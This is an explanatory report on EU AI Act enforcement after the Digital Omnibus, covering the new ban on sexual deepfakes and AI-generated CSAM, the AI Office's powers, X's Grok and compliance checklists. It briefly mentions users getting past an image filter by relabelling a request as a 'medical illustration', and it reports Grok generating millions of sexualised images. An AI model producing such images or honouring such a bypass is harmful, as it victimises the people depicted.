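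The ban on child sexual abuse material applies even without an identifiable victim and regardless of consent. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, explains that the ban can cover wholly synthetic images that do not originate from a photograph of a real child. The ban does not apply where national law recognises a defence, such as for police investigations or tests of a system's safeguards. A company that tests its filters in several countries would need to check the law in each.

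### When a provider breaks the bans

Suppose Modelco adds an image generator to its companion chatbot. Article 5(1a) prohibits Modelco from marketing the generator if its intended purpose is to make the banned material, for example if Modelco advertises it as a way to undress anyone in a photograph.

A general image generator can also break the bans if it makes such material in a foreseeable and reproducible way, without significant technical modification, and lacks adequate safeguards. If users can upload a colleague's photograph, ask the generator to remove her clothes and usually get a nude image, the result is foreseeable and reproducible. It probably would not meet this test if users first had to retrain the underlying model on pornography, or if a nude image appeared by accident once in thousands of attempts.

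The case would then depend on Modelco's safeguards. Recital 12 suggests removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and giving victims a way to report abuse. Modelco must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. For example, if users get past the filter by calling a request a "medical illustration", Modelco has to fix that.

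The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the banned material, while the recital also allows those that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. The difference could be large, because a filter that stopped 99% of a million monthly attempts would still let the generator produce 10,000 banned images. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the bans until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers must comply before they have its final interpretation.

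Which corrections are reasonable also depends on how the provider distributes the system. Modelco can update a chatbot on its own servers, but it cannot repair copies of open-source software that people have already downloaded. The recital mentions open-source releases for this reason. Allowing for this limit makes the duty realistic, but it also leaves unsafe copies in circulation.

A provider may still sell a tool for making sexual images of people who have consented. Under Recital 12, the provider should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox for the user would hardly be enough, since the person in the photograph would never see it. Because of these distinctions, Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the measure was "not a strict prohibition".

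### Businesses and private users

A deployer breaks the bans only if it uses a system in order to make the banned material. If an advertising agency asks Modelco's generator for a swimwear picture and accidentally gets a nude one, the agency has not broken the ban, even if Modelco's safeguards were inadequate. The agency does break the ban if it deliberately bypasses the filter to undress a model in a picture, even if Modelco has done everything the Act requires.

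Soares reports that the bans also apply to users who intentionally create such images, but they cover only professional users. Someone who makes a nude deepfake of a classmate at home is not a deployer under the Act, though criminal law may apply. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to comply. A person who makes an image but never shares it may not be committing that offence unless national law is stricter.

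| Who | Rule under the bans | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot maker with an image tool inside a very large platform | Provider's duties | AI Office |
| Small "nudifier" app built on another firm's model | Provider's duties | National authority |
| Business using either product | No use for the purpose of making banned material | National authority, unless the business belongs to the undertaking of a provider that the AI Office supervises |
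| Private person using either product | None | Police and courts, under criminal law |

For a small nudifier app, the national authority's main difficulty may be finding the provider. Any fine would also be small in absolute terms. A provider with a yearly turnover of €2 million faces at most €140,000, because the lower of the two limits on fines applies to SMEs. If the provider is outside the EU and does not respond to the authority, restricting access to its website may work better, but product law allows this only as a last resort.

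Selling the app through Apple's App Store, a designated very large platform, probably would not move its supervision to the AI Office. The AI Office supervises systems "integrated into" a platform, which hardly describes an app that people download and run on their phones. If it did, the AI Office would supervise every AI app in the store.

National authorities are therefore responsible for most enforcement against dedicated nudifiers, but many lacked the power to carry it out. Berdaï said in June that Luxembourg's regulator could not enforce the AI Act until the country passed its national law, although it could act under the GDPR where personal data was involved. She named Italy and Denmark among the few countries whose laws already allowed them to enforce the bans.

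### Grok and the first days of the ban

X's chatbot, Grok, did much to make sexual deepfakes a political issue in early 2026. Users could have Grok alter any photograph on X by entering a prompt under it, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites reports that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including thousands that appeared to show minors.

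On 26 January, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had asked X about Grok the previous September. It had also fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, but that fine concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, according to IT-Online.

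After the outcry, X stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing or sexual situations, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. But Soares reported in June that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

The Commission could not have used the AI Act's ban in January because the ban did not yet exist. Grok's image editing would probably have broken it, at least where the results exposed intimate parts, because users needed only a simple prompt to produce them. The figure of 3 million does not show how many images would have been illegal under the ban, since "sexualised" can include people in underwear.

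The AI Office can now ask whether Grok itself has adequate safeguards, while the DSA case concerns how X managed the risks to its users. Officials could test Grok using undercover accounts and photographs of volunteers. They would need evidence from after 2 December, because the AI Office cannot fine X under the ban for what Grok did in January.

The law firm Cooley states that the ban has no exemption for systems already on the market. The Omnibus supports this reading because it includes transitional rules for high-risk systems and for marking AI content, but none for the new bans. X would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that Grok is exempt because it was placed on the EU market before the ban and Article 5 prohibits providers only from "placing on the market" or "putting into service".

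No AI Act case against X is publicly known. The Commission sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta as the ban took effect. Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, reports that it asked how they protected users and stopped nudifier apps from spreading on their platforms. The reports do not give the legal basis, but it was probably the DSA, because the questions concern the distribution of other companies' apps. If so, the requests did not use the AI Office's new powers.

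Nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, after the deadline had passed, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law.

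One afternoon is too short to judge the authorities, but it does show that most of these operators were not going to leave the EU market voluntarily, although they had known the date since July. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

The Commission's AI Office supervises the chatbots that Meta and Google build on their own models, although NewsIreland.EU expects the AI Office of Ireland to lead enforcement because both companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish office is the national coordinator and has a role in enforcing the rules against small Irish providers and businesses that use AI.

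### What else authorities can enforce today

The eight older bans cover:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from personality or profiling alone
- untargeted scraping of faces
- emotion recognition at work or school, with medical and safety exceptions
- inferring sensitive traits, such as religion, from biometric data
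- most live facial recognition by police in public places

The bans on manipulation and exploitation matter most for the AI Office, because chatbots hold long private conversations with vulnerable people. National authorities will usually enforce the bans on police use.

Article 50 imposes transparency duties for ordinary AI products, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human editor has taken responsibility for.

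| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight older bans | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Two new bans | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose that a chatbot is a machine | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written text | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
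| Give notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Support AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |

Article 111(4) postponed the marking duty to 2 December only for some providers, although the Portuguese law firm VdA describes the delay as applying to providers generally. If Modelco launched its image generator in June 2026, it had until 2 December to add the marks, but if it launched in September, it needed them from the first day. All providers are now subject to the duty, and the 3% limit on fines applies, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Marking an image does not make it lawful, so a correctly marked nude deepfake can still be evidence that a provider broke the ban.

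The literacy duty is the weakest item in the table. Providers and deployers once had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, and under Article 4 they need not guarantee any particular level. The article still places the duty on companies first, although Cooley describes it as shifting towards the Commission and member states. A short, relevant course is probably enough, but a company that offers no training would struggle to comply.

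The Commission can also enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models, but it uses its separate powers over models for that.

### Rules that must wait

The delayed rules are the most demanding part of the Act. For Annex III systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools, authorities must wait until 2 December 2027 to enforce:

- the classification of systems as high-risk
- requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity
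- providers' duties to run a quality management system and correct faulty products
- deployers' duties to follow instructions, supervise the system and, in some cases, assess its effects on fundamental rights

The same rules begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Machinery will mostly follow its own law, because the Omnibus moved it to a part of Annex I where few of the AI Act's rules apply directly.

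The articles on incident reporting and assessment before sale have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because Article 113 postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. If Modelco's recruitment assistant discriminated against women before those rules apply, Modelco would not have to report it under Article 75(1a).

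Assessment before sale could have some practical effect in 2027. A company that needs an outside assessment to launch a facial recognition system just after 2 December 2027 will want a notified body to start months earlier. The AI Office therefore has to make arrangements with these bodies before the duty applies.

Companies can reduce that demand by launching early, since systems already on the market are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Under Recital 39, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, selling one unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Modelco's existing recruitment assistant could therefore avoid incident reporting even after December 2027. The exemption may not last long for an AI product, because replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change.

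### A retreat or a shift towards enforcement

The Omnibus can be seen as a retreat because it postpones the high-risk rules, exempts many older systems, narrows the definition of a safety component and weakens the literacy duty. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) instead criticises it for changing too little. She thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

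Other accounts stress the rules that still apply. Cooley calls the Omnibus "targeted relief, not a general reset", and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that it does not suspend or defer duties that already apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI* goes too far in claiming that nothing already in force was rolled back, since the same page says the literacy duty was softened. But it rightly calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary for any company affected by the new bans.

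Which description is accurate depends on the company. Toolco, which sells only a recruitment tool built on someone else's model, got 16 more months to comply and did not come under the AI Office. Modelco got the same delay for its recruitment assistant, but its chatbots and image generator are now subject to two more bans and to a single regulator that can inspect Modelco's offices and impose daily penalties.

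Across the EU, the delay has had the larger effect so far because it has already postponed detailed duties for recruitment, credit and other sensitive uses, while the AI Office's new powers have yet to produce a publicly known case. The new bans could change that, but national authorities are mainly responsible for acting against websites built specifically to digitally undress people, and several were still waiting for the laws they need to do so.

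## What law firms advise providers and deployers to do

Law firms published most of their general advice on the Omnibus between 2 July 2026, three days after the Council adopted it, and late August. The notes are free, but the firms sell the work they recommend in them, such as classifying AI systems, rewriting contracts and preparing for regulators, so they have a reason to make a new law sound urgent. Even so, most firms gave the AI Office's new powers only a few lines.

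Since September, firms seem to have written mainly about particular events, such as ChatGPT's designation, rather than Articles 75 to 75d as a whole. Their general advice therefore predates the AI Office's first requests for information and its October draft on access to the file.

### How much space the powers receive

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, published in late July or early August, is typical of law firms' advice. The firm lists nine changes, starting with the delay to the high-risk rules and ending with the AI Office. It tells model providers and large platforms to adapt their governance but does not explain how, and none of its seven recommended steps concerns enforcement.

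A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) also lists the AI Office last among eight practical priorities, but is more specific in advising affected providers to prepare for on-site inspections, binding commitments and fines. The firm's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published in June, had described the AI Office's competence as "exclusive but bounded".

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (29 July 2026) lists the powers seventh among eight changes. Orrick stresses that the AI Office will receive incident reports, take responsibility for pre-sale assessments and recover its costs. It also mentions information requests and inspections, but not fines. The incident reports and assessments will matter little before December 2027.

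National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likened the new enforcement powers to those of European competition regulators. A company that already has a procedure for competition inspections can therefore adapt it instead of writing a new one.

DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 2 July, is the earliest of the summer notes and has the fullest list of powers. It includes orders to keep data and to give access to AI systems, which most other firms omit. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act simplified*, on the political agreement of May, has a nearly as full list and mentions the safeguards for companies under investigation.

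Other firms say much less:

- Lewis Silkin, on 27 July, mentions the AI Office only because it may run a sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI.
- Cuatrecasas, on 28 July, gives the new powers one clause in the web summary of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* and leaves the details to an attached document.
- Cooley, by early August, describes the AI Office's competence over model makers' own products but not its new powers.
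- VdA, by late August, says only that the AI Office's supervisory role "has been clarified".
- McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), from August, has half a sentence on centralised enforcement.
- Burges Salmon's *The EU AI Act*, also from August, covers the AI Office's powers over models but leaves the new powers over systems out of its summary of the Omnibus.

Stephenson Harwood's *The “Digital Omnibus” on AI*, from late July, gives central supervision more prominence, listing it third of ten points. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, has eight chapters, none of them about the AI Office's powers.

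The imbalance is reasonable for most clients. The delay affects every company that uses recruitment software, and far more companies do that than train a general-purpose model. The supermarket chain loses little if its lawyers skip Article 75c, but Modelco could read several of these notes without learning that it faces daily penalties.

### Statements that do not match the law

The European Union's published text of the Omnibus contradicts or qualifies several of the firms' statements.

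| Firm | Statement | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Stephenson Harwood | The AI Office alone supervises systems based on a general-purpose model, with limited exceptions | This is true only if the same undertaking developed the model and the system, or if a very large platform is involved |
| DLA Piper | "Certain biometric systems" stay with national authorities | The exception is for critical infrastructure, not biometrics |
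| Cooley | National authorities keep the main role in sectors such as law enforcement | The exception covers systems that police forces provide, not systems that companies sell to them |
| A&O Shearman | The platform rule appears to have exceptions | The exceptions limit only the model-maker rule |
| McCann FitzGerald | The Omnibus centralises enforcement for "general-purpose AI" | The Commission already had sole authority over the models; the Omnibus gave it sole authority over certain systems |
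| National Law Review | Daily penalties punish "continuing infringements" | They enforce specific duties, such as admitting inspectors or obeying a decision |
| Burges Salmon | Every company except an SME faces the higher of the two limits on fines | Small mid-caps face the lower one, except for prohibited practices |

Stephenson Harwood's omission could mislead the most companies. Toolco, which builds its recruitment tool on Modelco's model, would conclude that the AI Office supervises it. It might then prepare for the AI Office and neglect the national authorities that actually supervise it.

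DLA Piper's mistake could mislead companies about who supervises them. Modelco would wrongly expect a national supervisor if it sold facial recognition built on its own model, and the AI Office if it sold a tool that cut the power when a grid overloaded. DLA Piper probably confused point 1 of Annex III, which covers biometrics, with point 2, which covers critical infrastructure.

DLA Piper also gives two deadlines for marking synthetic content made by systems already on the market before August 2026. Its text gives the correct date, 2 December 2026, but its table lists 2 December 2027, so a client who relied on the table would be a year late.

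White & Case's advice is accurate but too narrow. The AI Office also supervises a small software firm whose shopping assistant is part of Zalando's website, but that firm might not realise that the advice applies to it, because it is neither a model provider nor a large platform.

Wilson Sonsini wrote on 3 August that the AI Office could now enforce the duties on model providers and the rules on prohibited practices. The firm gave only one maximum fine, 3% of turnover, which is correct for breaches of the model providers' duties, but the maximum for a prohibited practice is 7%.

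Some law firms' summaries can mislead readers about which powers are new. Mishcon de Reya presents inspections as an addition, although the 2024 text of Article 75 already gave the AI Office the inspection powers of a market surveillance authority. Cooley lists the AI Office's enforcement powers among the things the Omnibus left unaffected. The Omnibus did leave their start date of 2 August unchanged, but it added rules on commitments, daily penalties and access to the file.

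### What most firms leave out

None of the summer notes from A&O Shearman, Cooley, DLA Piper, Orrick, Stephenson Harwood or White & Case explains that deployers outside the provider's group stay under national supervision, not the AI Office's. Most of the notes' readers are probably deployers, and one sentence would have been enough to tell them this.

The omission also matters for CMS's main example, Microsoft Copilot, which CMS describes as a system built on a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. If Microsoft and OpenAI are not one undertaking, national authorities supervise Microsoft as the provider of that version of Copilot. If Microsoft switched Copilot to its own model, or built it into its search engine Bing, the AI Office would take over. An employer that uses Copilot would keep its national supervisor, but would have to send a complaint about Microsoft to a different authority.

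The firms' advice also omits the wider reach of the AI Office's fines. Several firms tell clients that the Omnibus softened the duty to support AI literacy among staff, and White & Case concludes that businesses face less risk if individual employees know too little. Modelco's duty has become easier to meet, but Article 75c now lets the AI Office fine it up to 3% of turnover for ignoring that duty.

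Another new fine concerns cooperation between suppliers. A&O Shearman and DLA Piper say that the amended Article 25 requires suppliers to give more help to companies that build high-risk systems with their technology, including documentation, information about known limitations and technical access for testing. Neither mentions that the Omnibus also added these duties to the list in Article 99(4), so a supplier that refuses to help could be fined up to the 3% limit once the duties apply. Toolco could use the possibility of a fine in negotiations with Modelco.

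The firms also say little about the limits on inspections. An A&O Shearman analysis of the drafts, published on Mondaq before the May agreement, noted that inspections would need a judge's authorisation where national law required it. The firm's July note warns of inspections but doesn't mention this requirement. Companies need to understand both the inspection powers and this limit, because staff may hand over too much if they think the powers are unlimited, or obstruct a lawful inspection if they overestimate the judge's role.

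### A checklist for a provider

The last column shows whether each step for Modelco comes from a law firm or follows from the legal text.

| Step | What Modelco does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| List every AI product | Records who developed the model, whose name is on the product and where customers use it | Firms: Burges Salmon, DLA Piper |
| Match each product to a supervisor | Enters the AI Office for both products, and a national authority for any medical module | Text: Article 75(1) |
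| Decide who answers an information request | Appoints an owner and a deputy, and arranges legal review and accuracy checks | Firm: Wilson Sonsini |
| Identify the legal basis before replying | Checks whether the request concerns a system or a model, and whether it is binding | Text: Articles 75a and 91 |
| Keep records retrievable | Stores test results, risk assessments and reasons for design decisions | Firm: Burges Salmon |
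| Be able to stop automatic deletion | Tests whether engineers can suspend the 30-day deletion of chats within hours | Text: Article 75a(6) |
| Prepare for an inspection | Trains reception staff and names a lawyer and an engineer to meet officials | Firm for the general advice: A&O Shearman; text for the details: Article 75a(4) |
| Find outside lawyers and technical experts | Checks that they have no conflicts of interest and could study a confidential file | Text: the October draft regulation |

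If Modelco receives a letter in Dublin with questions about the companion chatbot, it should first check who sent it. Ireland announced its own AI Office on 30 July, and McCann FitzGerald describes it as effectively the country's AI regulator. The Irish office could be asking on behalf of the Commission's AI Office, or for itself about another matter.

The owner of the request then records the deadline, gives each question to the engineer who knows the answer and sends the draft to a lawyer. Wilson Sonsini designed this procedure for requests about models, but it works equally well for requests about products. The accuracy check deserves the most time, because a misleading reply can lead to a fine even where failing to reply would not.

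The reply should also match what Modelco tells national authorities and customers. Article 75a(7), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, requires the AI Office to share information from monitoring by its appointed experts with the relevant national authorities. If Modelco tells those experts that the recruitment assistant performs badly on part-time careers, but tells the supermarket chain that the assistant has no known weaknesses, the Spanish authority could notice the difference.

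A&O Shearman advises providers to prepare for inspections but gives no procedure, though providers can derive one from the text. The receptionist calls the named lawyer and engineer and does not turn officials away. The lawyer notes the inspection's stated subject and purpose, checks whether Irish law requires a judge's authorisation, and objects in writing if a search goes beyond that subject. An employee accompanies each official and keeps a duplicate of everything the official copies. For a remote inspection, the engineer needs a way to give officials access to the relevant systems without exposing unrelated customer data.

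Modelco should separate and clearly label any disputed legal advice, and explain why it is confidential. A blanket refusal would be risky. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, which predates the Omnibus, warns that the Commission can penalise a company that unlawfully uses legal privilege to withhold information, and that in competition cases the Commission can treat a lack of cooperation as an aggravating circumstance.

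Companies may also need the same records in court. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act, and A&O Shearman advises companies to keep documentation that would withstand both these claims and regulators' questions. An AI Office decision against the chatbot would be public, so a consumer group could use it to support a claim for users who had lost money. This gives Modelco another reason to consider offering commitments early.

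### A checklist for a deployer

The supermarket chain's list is shorter, and more of it depends on what its supplier will agree to.

| Step | What the chain does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that its supervisor is national | Identifies the Spanish authority responsible for recruitment tools and checks that the chain is not in Modelco's group | Text: Article 75(1) |
| Check that it has not become a provider | Asks whether staff have turned a general chatbot into a tool that ranks applicants | Firm: CMS |
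| Obtain documents from the supplier | Asks for instructions, known limitations, test results and notice of model updates | Firms: DLA Piper, A&O Shearman, adapted from their advice on supply contracts |
| Keep evidence of its own conduct | Records staff training and how staff reviewed the rankings | Firm for training records: White & Case; text for oversight: Article 26 |
| Require notice of AI Office action | Adds a contract term covering restrictions, recalls and binding commitments | Follows from the text: Article 75(1d) requires notice only to authorities |
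| Keep a substitute ready | Saves applications outside the assistant and keeps a manual way to rank them | Follows from the text: Article 75a(1) lets the AI Office order a recall |

Obtaining the documents may be the hardest step. DLA Piper recommends contract terms on testing, logging, failure modes, audit rights and help with regulators. Article 25 will give Toolco some legal support for such demands. The chain only uses a finished product, so it has to bargain for anything beyond the instructions and information that the Act guarantees to deployers. A national chain may succeed, but a single shop on Modelco's standard terms probably will not, and should at least save the instructions and any published test results.

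If Modelco breaks the Act, the chain can complain through the AI Act Complaint Tool, which Burges Salmon says covers providers that the AI Office supervises. Toolco can raise problems with the underlying model through a separate channel for downstream providers, which opened on 31 July.

The firms' summer notes do not discuss what happens to customers when the AI Office restricts a product. If the AI Office decided to act against the recruitment assistant in November 2028, while the chain had 3,000 applications waiting for the Christmas season, Article 75 would not require the Office to warn the chain.

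A withdrawal stops Modelco from supplying the assistant to new customers, so the chain could perhaps keep using it until its subscription came up for renewal. But the AI Office's findings might still trigger the chain's duty under Article 26(5) to stop using a risky system. A recall would take the assistant out of use.

The chain would therefore benefit from a contract term requiring Modelco to warn it as soon as the AI Office proposed a restriction in its preliminary findings. Modelco may resist, because customers could leave before it had a chance to defend itself. Requiring the chain to keep the warning confidential would partly address that concern. If Modelco still refused, the chain would have to rely on its substitute, which it should test before the busy season by having staff rank a sample of applications without the assistant.
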